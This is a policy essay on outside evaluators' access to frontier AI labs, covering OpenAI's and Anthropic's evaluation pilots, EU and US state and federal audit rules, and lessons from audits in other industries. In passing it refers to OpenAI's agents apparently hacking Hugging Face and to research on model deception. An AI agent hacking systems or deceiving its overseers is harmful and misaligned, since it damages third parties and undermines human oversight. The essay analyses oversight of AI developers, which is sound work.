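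More charitably, OpenAI may have started with one run and intended to provide the rest later. Chen referred to initial access, and OpenAI had said Apollo would assess the claims in two stages. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on everything else. But even for the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models" in its November post. One run seems to fall short of the plural "models", although "selected" gave OpenAI room to choose.

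Neither side has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not explained which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. The other three evaluators declined to comment to TechCrunch or didn't respond. They may have been satisfied, or they may not have wanted to argue publicly with a company whose models they were about to study.

Apollo knew the terms were weak when it signed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier called the pilot an ambitious first step but said it did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted an agreement that let OpenAI decide much of the scope, presumably because it expected OpenAI to decide generously or expected better terms later. Talks were still open on 5 December.

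### Why OpenAI gave less than Anthropic

METR is the best comparison because it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about a month apart. Anthropic gave it access close to that of an internal risk team, while OpenAI gave it access to one training run. METR's skill, reputation and refusal of payment were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The tasks differed, but OpenAI chose a narrower task than METR had proposed.

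A long relationship with a company doesn't explain much about who gets broad access either. METR had tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4, and Apollo had worked with OpenAI on research into deception and on training meant to prevent it. If such a relationship were enough, both should have had broad access.

One plausible explanation is that Altman promised more than his company had prepared to give. Amodei announced a plan for Anthropic, and Altman pledged to match it. OpenAI's staff then had to work out what employee-like access would involve at a company with different systems and legal problems. This would fit Korbak's description of an overpromise, but there is no public record of what OpenAI had planned before September.

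Legal risk may also have made OpenAI more cautious. California sued the company around the time of the November announcement, and an evaluator's notes about unsafe behaviour could be useful to the other side in a lawsuit. But the Hugging Face hack also gave OpenAI more reason to convince people that outsiders could check its work. Legal risk is a better explanation for why OpenAI restricted written evidence and staff interviews than for why it limited METR to one training run.

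OpenAI also admitted more organisations than Anthropic did. Anthropic can watch six METR employees more easily than OpenAI can watch teams from four evaluators, especially if some team members later work for a competitor. OpenAI may therefore have given shallower access in exchange for wider expertise. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asked for both several evaluators at each company and senior-level access, so admitting more organisations meets only one of the two requests.

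OpenAI attributes the narrow terms to a lack of standards for embedded evaluations. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time". Transluce's agreement gives this claim some support, because both sides intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. They have not settled the details, so it won't be clear until then whether the narrow terms were a first step.

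There are also reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's better record. Its agreement with METR was only seven weeks old in early December, and such agreements are hardest to keep when an evaluator asks for something embarrassing. Anthropic also doesn't offer every evaluator the terms it gave METR.

### Whether publicity can enforce a promise

Public promises gave evaluators something to quote when companies asked for more control. This may help explain why Anthropic's position seemed to soften between 5 and 8 October. Reuters published its report on 13 October, too late to have caused the change, although questions from reporters might have. The evaluators' open letter may have helped too.

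Public criticism had less effect in November. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, journalists and researchers had said the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI responded by describing how to request more access, but did not promise to grant it. When Meinke complained in December, Chen again said that Apollo could ask for more. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had acted on safety and not just talked about it.

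One difficulty is that outsiders often can't tell whether the company or the evaluator is right. As an illustration, suppose broader access would do a company 5 units of harm through staff time and the risk of leaks, while breaking its promise would do 8 units of harm through lost trust if everyone believed the evaluator's complaint. The company would then do better to grant the access. If only half the public believed the complaint, refusing would do just 4 units of harm, and the company would do better to refuse. In this example, the company gives way only if more than five in eight people believe the complaint.

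Such complaints are harder to prove because "employee-like access" is vague. OpenAI can point to source code, training records and meetings with engineers, all of which employees have, while critics can cite the approved list and the lack of Slack access, restrictions that ordinary employees don't face. A promise to let evaluators contact any employee without notifying management would have been much easier to check.

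Transluce has the right to publish each of its requests and OpenAI's response, which would inform the public better than a general complaint. Readers could see, for example, that Transluce asked for a set of training transcripts and OpenAI refused. The company should also have to give a reason, so that readers can judge whether the refusal was reasonable. Meinke's complaint would have been more persuasive with this kind of record.

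The timing of disclosure also matters. Transluce's pilot will end around mid-January 2027, and Apollo's will last longer. If these evaluators disclose a refusal only in a final report, OpenAI may already have trained or released another model by then. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood described gaps in their evidence in drafts, and OpenAI gave them more data before they published. A company has more reason to respond before publication, because it can still improve what the public will read.

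A public complaint during the work can have a similar effect, but it may also strain the relationship. Chen's response shows that OpenAI regarded Meinke's post as pressure in a negotiation. There is no public evidence that the company punished Apollo for it. But Apollo will need OpenAI's permission for its next assessment, and the current agreement doesn't appear to guarantee that permission.

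## What current and proposed laws give evaluators

By early December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI safety, and Congress was considering a bill that would go further than any of the state laws. None of them gives an outside evaluator the right to pick a model and test it. The EU can send experts to examine a model, and Illinois will require companies to hire an auditor starting in 2028. California and New York mostly require companies to disclose whether and how much they used outsiders.

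### Rights and duties, audits and tests

These laws mostly create duties that companies owe to the state, rather than a right of access that evaluators could enforce themselves, for example by going to court. A company has to admit someone, but only officials can act if it doesn't, so an evaluator who is refused needs a regulator or prosecutor with the time and interest to pursue the case.

The laws also differ in what the outsider checks. A compliance audit examines whether a company did what the law or its own policy required, while a model test examines what the model can do or tends to do. Suppose a company's policy promises to test whether each major model can help with biological weapons. An auditor who finds records of those tests can confirm that the company complied, even if the tests were too weak to reveal a dangerous ability. An evaluator with access to the model might find that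 ability in a week but learn nothing about the company's other practices.

The table compares the rules on six points. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, has two rows because it would create two kinds of review.

| Rules | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the company must open | Who controls publication | If the company refuses | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | The Commission | The model, through an API or other means, including source code | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since 2 August 2026 |
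| EU Code of Practice | The company | Left to contract; model access after release is free | Adequate access before release, with exceptions; some access after release | Left to contract before release; after release, the company can normally delay findings by at most 30 business days | The company has to justify itself to the EU's AI Office | Since August 2025, for companies that signed |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company, but not according to the result | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The law requires publication; the company can redact | The company breaches a duty to the state | From 1 January 2028 |
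| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company | The company, but not according to the result | Nothing | The report goes to the company | The auditor records the gap in its report | Rules due by 1 January 2028; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The company, if it uses one | Not specified | Nothing to evaluators | The company | No penalty for turning an evaluator away | SB 53 since 1 January 2026; RAISE from 1 January 2027 |
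| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | The company | The company, but not according to the result | All reasonably necessary records, staff and systems | The company publishes a summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Not law; one year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act: licensed assessment | The company, from a licensed list | Not specified, presumably the company | The same, unredacted and on request | The government gets the report when the company does; the company publishes a redacted version | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Not law; one year after the first licence |

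### The EU's powers over models

The European Commission has the strongest power now in force. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a company. If these don't settle whether the company is complying, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, a large-scale danger posed by the most capable models. A formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation.

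The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and the Act doesn't let the company choose them. The company has to provide access through an API or other technical means, including source code, so the evaluation can go well beyond black-box testing. The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline, and it may first discuss internal tests and safeguards with the company. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

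A private evaluator can't start this process, but it can send evidence to the AI Office or the scientific panel and hope that the Commission appoints it. METR, which already has a small contract to advise the office, would be a plausible candidate. The company couldn't negotiate down an appointed expert's access, but the expert would be working for the Commission and might not be free to publish, because the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and source code.

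Even so, the power could help an evaluator in ordinary negotiations, because a company that turns away a credible evaluator risks facing the same people later with the Commission's backing. The effect depends on how often the Commission uses the power, and companies will soon notice if it rarely does.

Article 92 is also poorly suited to meeting the demand for access during training, because the Act's duties mostly apply to models on the EU market. A model that a company uses only internally may fall outside those duties. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

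### What the EU Code of Practice promises

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it has not agreed to follow the Code's rules on outside evaluators.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

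The company initially decides whether either exception applies. The second exception could undermine evaluators who hold out together for better terms, because if every qualified organisation rejected a weak offer, the company could report that it had found no one. The AI Office could respond that they refused because of the terms, but it would need to know what those terms were. Evaluators therefore have a reason to send the office a copy of any terms they reject.

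After release, signatories also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its reasoning traces, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to provide the version with the fewest safeguards for a similarly safe model. Signatories set and publish their own criteria for choosing these evaluators, which still gives them some room to exclude critics.

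The Code protects these evaluators better than the American laws do. A signatory agrees not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

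This comes close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024, with a firm limit on delay, but it applies only to access after release. For tests before release, the Code says companies should include available outside reports in what they send the AI Office, while leaving evaluators in control of publishing their findings. Existing confidentiality obligations still apply, however, and these could include a contract that gives the company an approval right.

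An evaluator that suffers retaliation can complain to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't give it a legal claim of its own. The company's promise not to retaliate is part of how it shows the Commission that it complies with the Act.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year under SB 315, enacted in July 2026. The requirement applies to each company from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

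The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor also needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This is a compliance audit, and the company's main obligation is to follow the safety framework it wrote itself.

The audit could still reveal more than whether staff followed the framework. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), companies must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and large developers must normally send it a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. An auditor who sees the underlying records could compare them with what the company told the state. If OpenAI's agents hacked another company in 2028, for example,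 the auditor could check when staff first had reason to believe it had happened and how long they took to report it.

The independence rules are fairly strict about money. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor and the developer can have no financial interest between them except payment for the audit, which can't depend on the result. It isn't clear whether Accenture would meet this requirement, given its other business with Anthropic. The auditor must also get the materials it reasonably needs, but only after the company has hired it. This is the closest thing to a right of access in any American law so far.

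The Illinois law therefore improves the auditor's position during the audit but not before it, because the company can still hire the lenient rival from the earlier bargaining example. That rival would have to show its competence and meet the conflict-of-interest rules, and because the report must be public, a careless audit could embarrass both the rival and the company. But the published report can contain redactions, and readers won't have the records behind it.

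Illinois also gives employees more protection than the other two states. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Employees can also use a hotline run by the state's attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protection. A hotline would help an employee who knows that a company misled its auditor, but it doesn't protect employees who speak candidly with an embedded evaluator in everyday conversations.

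### Disclosure in California and New York

California approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though a company that used none can comply by saying so.

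An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act, as first introduced in 2025, would also have required an annual third-party audit, with access to the materials the auditor needed. The legislature dropped the audit before passing the bill that June.

The version that passed could still have helped evaluators indirectly, because it prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that had refused an outside test would have found it harder to argue in court that it had acted reasonably, so releasing a model without a review would have been less attractive. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed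 the prohibition. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

So in both states, evaluators get publicity rather than access. That publicity is useful when a company has promised a lot. If its framework commits it to outside testing before every major release, the state can hold it to that public promise. But a company that expects trouble has a reason to write a vaguer framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit Illinois's most significant departure from the other two states.

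### California's licence and register

On 9 September 2026, California added two laws on AI auditors. CIO Dive described them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. The laws regulate the outsiders that companies hire, but don't require any company to hire one.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. As enacted, the law doesn't require any developer to engage one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A designated organisation can accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report its methods and funding to the state each year, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

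A more ambitious earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write both minimum and more demanding standards for AI systems. The final law instead leaves the agency to develop its criteria with working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Engineers know which tests are practical, but their employers have an interest in criteria that evaluators convenient to them can meet.

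The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. Companies do have one legal reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard under the law is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it. The law thus avoids the broad liability shield that Brundage and colleagues warned against, although a company might still hope a favourable audit impresses a jury.

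AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody can sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That definition probably excludes tests of what a model can do. It probably also excludes a researcher's own study of a public model, since covered auditors work on someone else's behalf. The registration fee can't exceed the cost of running the scheme, so the register shouldn't keep small evaluators out.

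The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes one of the terms evaluators have asked for. Every audit report must describe its limitations, including "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or give the evaluator a right to tell the public about those limitations.

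The conflict-of-interest rules have gaps too. Auditors can't seek a job at the company during the audit, and can't work on the audit if they held a relevant post there in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law doesn't. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. This is reasonable because those rules are well established, but it also makes entry slightly easier for large accounting firms than for AI specialists.

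### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would create separate reviews for two sizes of company, with size based on the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

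#### The annual compliance audit

Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. A company could therefore no longer be sure of passing by writing a weak framework and following it.

The auditor would get timely access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. For security, the company could require the auditor to work on the premises and could restrict copying and even note-taking. For this audit, the bill doesn't require those security rules to be narrow. Restrictions on copying are reasonable when the documents describe how to train a model, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

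#### The licensed assessment

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, praises it for having these organisations judge whether a company's framework is adequate instead of fixing technical standards in law. Judging whether the framework is adequate is much better than checking whether the company obeyed it. The bill also covers the internal use of models, which most of the state rules cover only through reports.

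The bill defines adequate mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could be permissive. Suppose a company expects its model to bring $50 billion in benefits and the assessor thinks it has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. An organisation that specialises in finding dangers has no particular skill in forecasting benefits, so it may have to rely on the company's figures.

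The assessor's powers would be much stronger than the standard. It could request unredacted records and access to staff and systems at any time. The company's security rules would have to be narrowly tailored to protect secrets. The assessor would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could correct a mistake but couldn't stop the government from seeing the criticism. Every report would have to describe any material limits on the assessor's access.

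If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the penalty for defying such an order at up to $10 million a day for each violation.

A company that refused access would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. At that rate, a single violation would have to last 600 days to match the maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover, which is $600 million. The assessor could claim access directly, but only officials could enforce the claim. If a company refused, the assessor couldn't sue, but it could refer the refusal to the federal attorney general and to state attorneys general who have chosen to take part.

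The company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It could redact trade secrets and a few other kinds of information, but only as far as reasonably necessary, and would have to describe and justify each redaction. If a federal or state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The assessor would have no right to request that review, even though it knows best what the company removed.

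#### Would assessors be lenient?

The company would choose its own assessor. The bill sets no minimum length for an appointment, so the company could replace a strict assessor with a more lenient one, as long as the new one was also licensed.

The licence does provide some protection. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the organisation had verified turned out to lack adequate mitigation. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the company had ignored it. An assessor would therefore risk its whole business by being lenient to please one client, and could protect itself with a written record of its findings and recommendations. This may be the bill's most useful feature for evaluators, although it works only if someone later discovers the failure.

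Another provision would weaken that incentive by barring people harmed by a catastrophe from suing a licensed assessor unless they showed wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This addresses the concern that assessors would refuse risky work for fear of ruinous claims. But it would also protect careless ones, so the main penalty for poor work would be losing the licence.

The bill's drafters seem to have expected some of these problems. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to report each year on how many assessors have licences and whether they are independent of the industry.

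#### Where the bill stands

The bill is not close to becoming law in its July form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The July text would also have removed the rights that states have just created. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws targeted. Congress could have ended the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place.

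On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hasn't released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and wants to add audits of how companies use AI to build new models. Her fellow Democrat Ted Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

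Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which makes some federal audit law more likely. But President Trump could veto it, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any legislation as uncertain. Even a law passed quickly would take time to help evaluators. If the July version became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first organisation then got its licence in January 2028, companies would have until January 2029 to hire a licensed organisation.

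### One offer under two regimes

Suppose a company is about to release a flagship model. It offers an evaluator two weeks of black-box access and insists on approving the report. The evaluator wants four weeks, a version without safeguards, and freedom to publish.

#### In the EU, now

This analysis assumes the company has signed the Code. Two weeks is ten business days, half the time the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Black-box access might be enough for some risks, but evaluators would usually need more access to a flagship model that has no safer predecessor for comparison. The Code doesn't expressly forbid a clause requiring approval before release, though such a clause conflicts with the Code's expectation that evaluators control the publication of their findings.

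The evaluator can't insist on better terms. It can cite the Code in the negotiation, and if that fails, it can turn the offer down and tell the AI Office why. It should do this before signing a confidentiality agreement that covers the terms. If it accepts the offer, it can ask for a clause that lets it describe the limits on its work. It could also apply for access after release, when the company would normally have to let it publish within 30 business days.

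The company can improve its offer, look for an evaluator who will accept the existing one, or claim one of the exceptions. If no outsider tests the model, the company has to explain in its report to the AI Office why an exception applied. It could also release the model without following the Code and argue that its internal tests met the Act's requirements, though a signatory that did this would face questions.

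The AI Office can ask the company for the correspondence and test results. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can order its own evaluation and appoint the same evaluator to do it. The company's approval clause and two-week limit wouldn't apply to that work. But the model might be on the market for months before the evaluation is finished. The evaluator would also report to the Commission, so the public might never see the full findings.

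#### In Illinois, in 2028

The Illinois audit requirement does not cover the same offer, because the law requires an audit of compliance and the evaluator wants to test a model. The company can make the offer, withdraw it, or release the model with no outside test. It only has to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists this disclosure among the Act's requirements.

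The evaluator can refuse and say so publicly, unless it has signed something that prevents this, but it has no right it can enforce. Its best hope is the company's own framework. If the company promises there to allow outside testing for at least 20 business days, a two-week test breaks that promise, and the annual auditor should report the breach. If the company promises only to use outside experts "where appropriate", the auditor will probably find no breach.

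If the company has hired this evaluator as its annual auditor, the evaluator can demand the materials it reasonably needs for the audit, and the company can't suppress the report, because the law requires publication. The auditor could ask to see the results of the company's own tests on the new model, but whether it could run new tests is less certain. It might argue that it can't judge the company's controls without trying them, and the company might reply that the records are enough.

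Only the state can settle that dispute, and its officials may not learn of it until they read the audit report, up to a year after the release. Meanwhile, the company can keep using the model, and it can hire a different auditor for the next audit.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would change this outcome for the very largest companies. A licensed assessor wouldn't need the offer, because it could request access to the model's systems whenever it reasonably needed them. Its report would also reach the government without the company's approval. An unlicensed evaluator would be in the same position as in Illinois unless the assessor hired it as a subcontractor. Subcontracting might be the easiest way for a small specialist such as Apollo Research to benefit from the bill, but the specialist would then depend on the assessor's goodwill as well as its own skill.

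### Investigations and lawsuits

Officials can also obtain evidence that evaluators can't. According to Reuters, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. It normally keeps this evidence confidential, so evaluators would learn little unless the agency hired them as experts or brought a public case. A settlement could help evaluators more, because the FTC has often required companies that settle to accept regular outside assessments for years, and it could write access and publication terms into such an order.

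California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents is a better route to public evidence. The state can use discovery to demand internal records and question employees under oath. OpenAI will probably ask the court to keep much of this secret, but court filings in California are public by default, and a judge has to find a good reason to seal them. The state may also need experts to interpret the agents' transcripts, which would give some evaluators access that OpenAI couldn't refuse. But they would be paid witnesses for one side, so people would see them as less neutral.

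Congress may become a third source when Democrats take control in January 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups have signalled that congressional oversight will cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Committees can subpoena documents and, unlike the FTC, often publish what they find.

These routes all deal mainly with things that have already gone wrong, and none gives an evaluator access to test the next model. They may also make companies more guarded, since lawyers can demand an evaluator's notes too. But they make it riskier for a company to mislead an evaluator. If OpenAI tells METR that it knows of no other incidents, and a court later releases records of several, METR can compare those records with what OpenAI said.

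## Has compulsory auditing made auditors stronger in other industries?

A law that requires audits creates customers who may not want a careful audit. The company needs a report that satisfies the law, and if it can choose its auditor, it has reason to prefer one that is cheap, quick and lenient. Strict auditors then lose clients to lenient ones. The regulator receives many favourable reports, and the public may feel safer than it would with no audits at all. On this view, a mandate for outside AI evaluation would mostly help the lenient rival from the earlier bargaining example.

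Other industries have had compulsory audits for decades, and their experience supports the sceptics who doubt that a mandate alone makes auditors stronger. But some industries also changed who chooses the auditor, who pays, or who checks the auditor's work, and those changes had more effect.

| Case | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories in Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory, at a negotiated price | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
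| Factories in Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool, at a fixed fee | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings |
| Credit ratings | The borrower | The borrower, since the early 1970s | Investors, when borrowers default |
| US company accounts since 2002 | A committee of the company's board | The company | Inspectors from an oversight board |
| Large online platforms in the EU | The platform | The platform | The European Commission, if it investigates |
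| Large US banks | The government | Mostly the banks, through official fees | The examiner's own agency |

### A mandate that failed in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where audits were compulsory for 13 years before anyone changed how the market worked. In 1995, farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring polluting factories to hire outside auditors, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported a later experiment in Gujarat.

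The written rules looked strict. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

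Gujarat therefore already had several of the protections now proposed for AI auditors, including licensing and rotation. But plants still chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking the readings at all.

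The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, considered the reports too inaccurate to use. Manufacturers then went to court to end the programme, complaining that it was useless because the board did nothing with the reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the court kept the mandate in 2010 and ordered the board to act on the audits.

### What the experiment changed

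Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around Gujarat's two largest cities, and randomly put 233 into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
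3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about 10 days after the auditor's.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7% of plants, but the colleges found them above it at 59%. Auditors had also reported readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, at 73% of plants, while the colleges found such readings at only 19%, and honest mistakes would not cluster just under the limit.

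Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance when it worked under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that an evaluator who is lenient with a company under one set of terms may be strict under another.

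Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimated fall is also partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

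The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. More accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behavior mainly at plants the regulator was likely to punish.

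### Which change mattered

The mandate applied to both groups, so it didn't cause the improvement. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still do poor work if nobody checked it. Rechecks would have little effect if plants could still reward leniency by hiring the same auditor again. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for paying for accuracy. But everyone in the new system got the bonuses at the same time, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

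The mandate still mattered, because without it a plant could have turned away any auditor it didn't like. Even with the mandate, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule covered them, but others seem to have knowingly risked a penalty. The researchers suspect that especially dirty plants did this under the old system.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system also cost about $1,300 more per plant, against $7,300 in benefits, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

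### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012 but needed the court's permission, which came in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so neither the regulator nor the plant chooses them. Plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL is a research network whose members ran the experiment.

The board left out the rechecks. They were still missing in 2019, when 3ie reported that officials had given no reason. 3ie suggested that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the omission. An assigned auditor whose work nobody repeats can still skip the readings or take a bribe, and the experiment doesn't show how well assigning auditors works without rechecks.

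Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar systems but kept their existing rules, under which plants certified their own compliance. 3ie thinks Gujarat found reform easier partly because it already had compulsory audits and trained auditors. That is an argument for passing an imperfect AI mandate and improving it later, but Gujarat had unreliable audits for almost two decades before it changed the rules. According to TaxTMI, India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also require random assignment.

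### When borrowers began to pay for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Regulation guarantees much of the demand for their work. Many pension funds can hold only bonds above a certain grade, and insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, so a company that wants to borrow from them needs a rating.

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

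Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved a borrower roughly $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the borrower, such as those likely to bring higher fees. Jiang and colleagues conclude that borrowers gained bargaining power when they started to pay for ratings.

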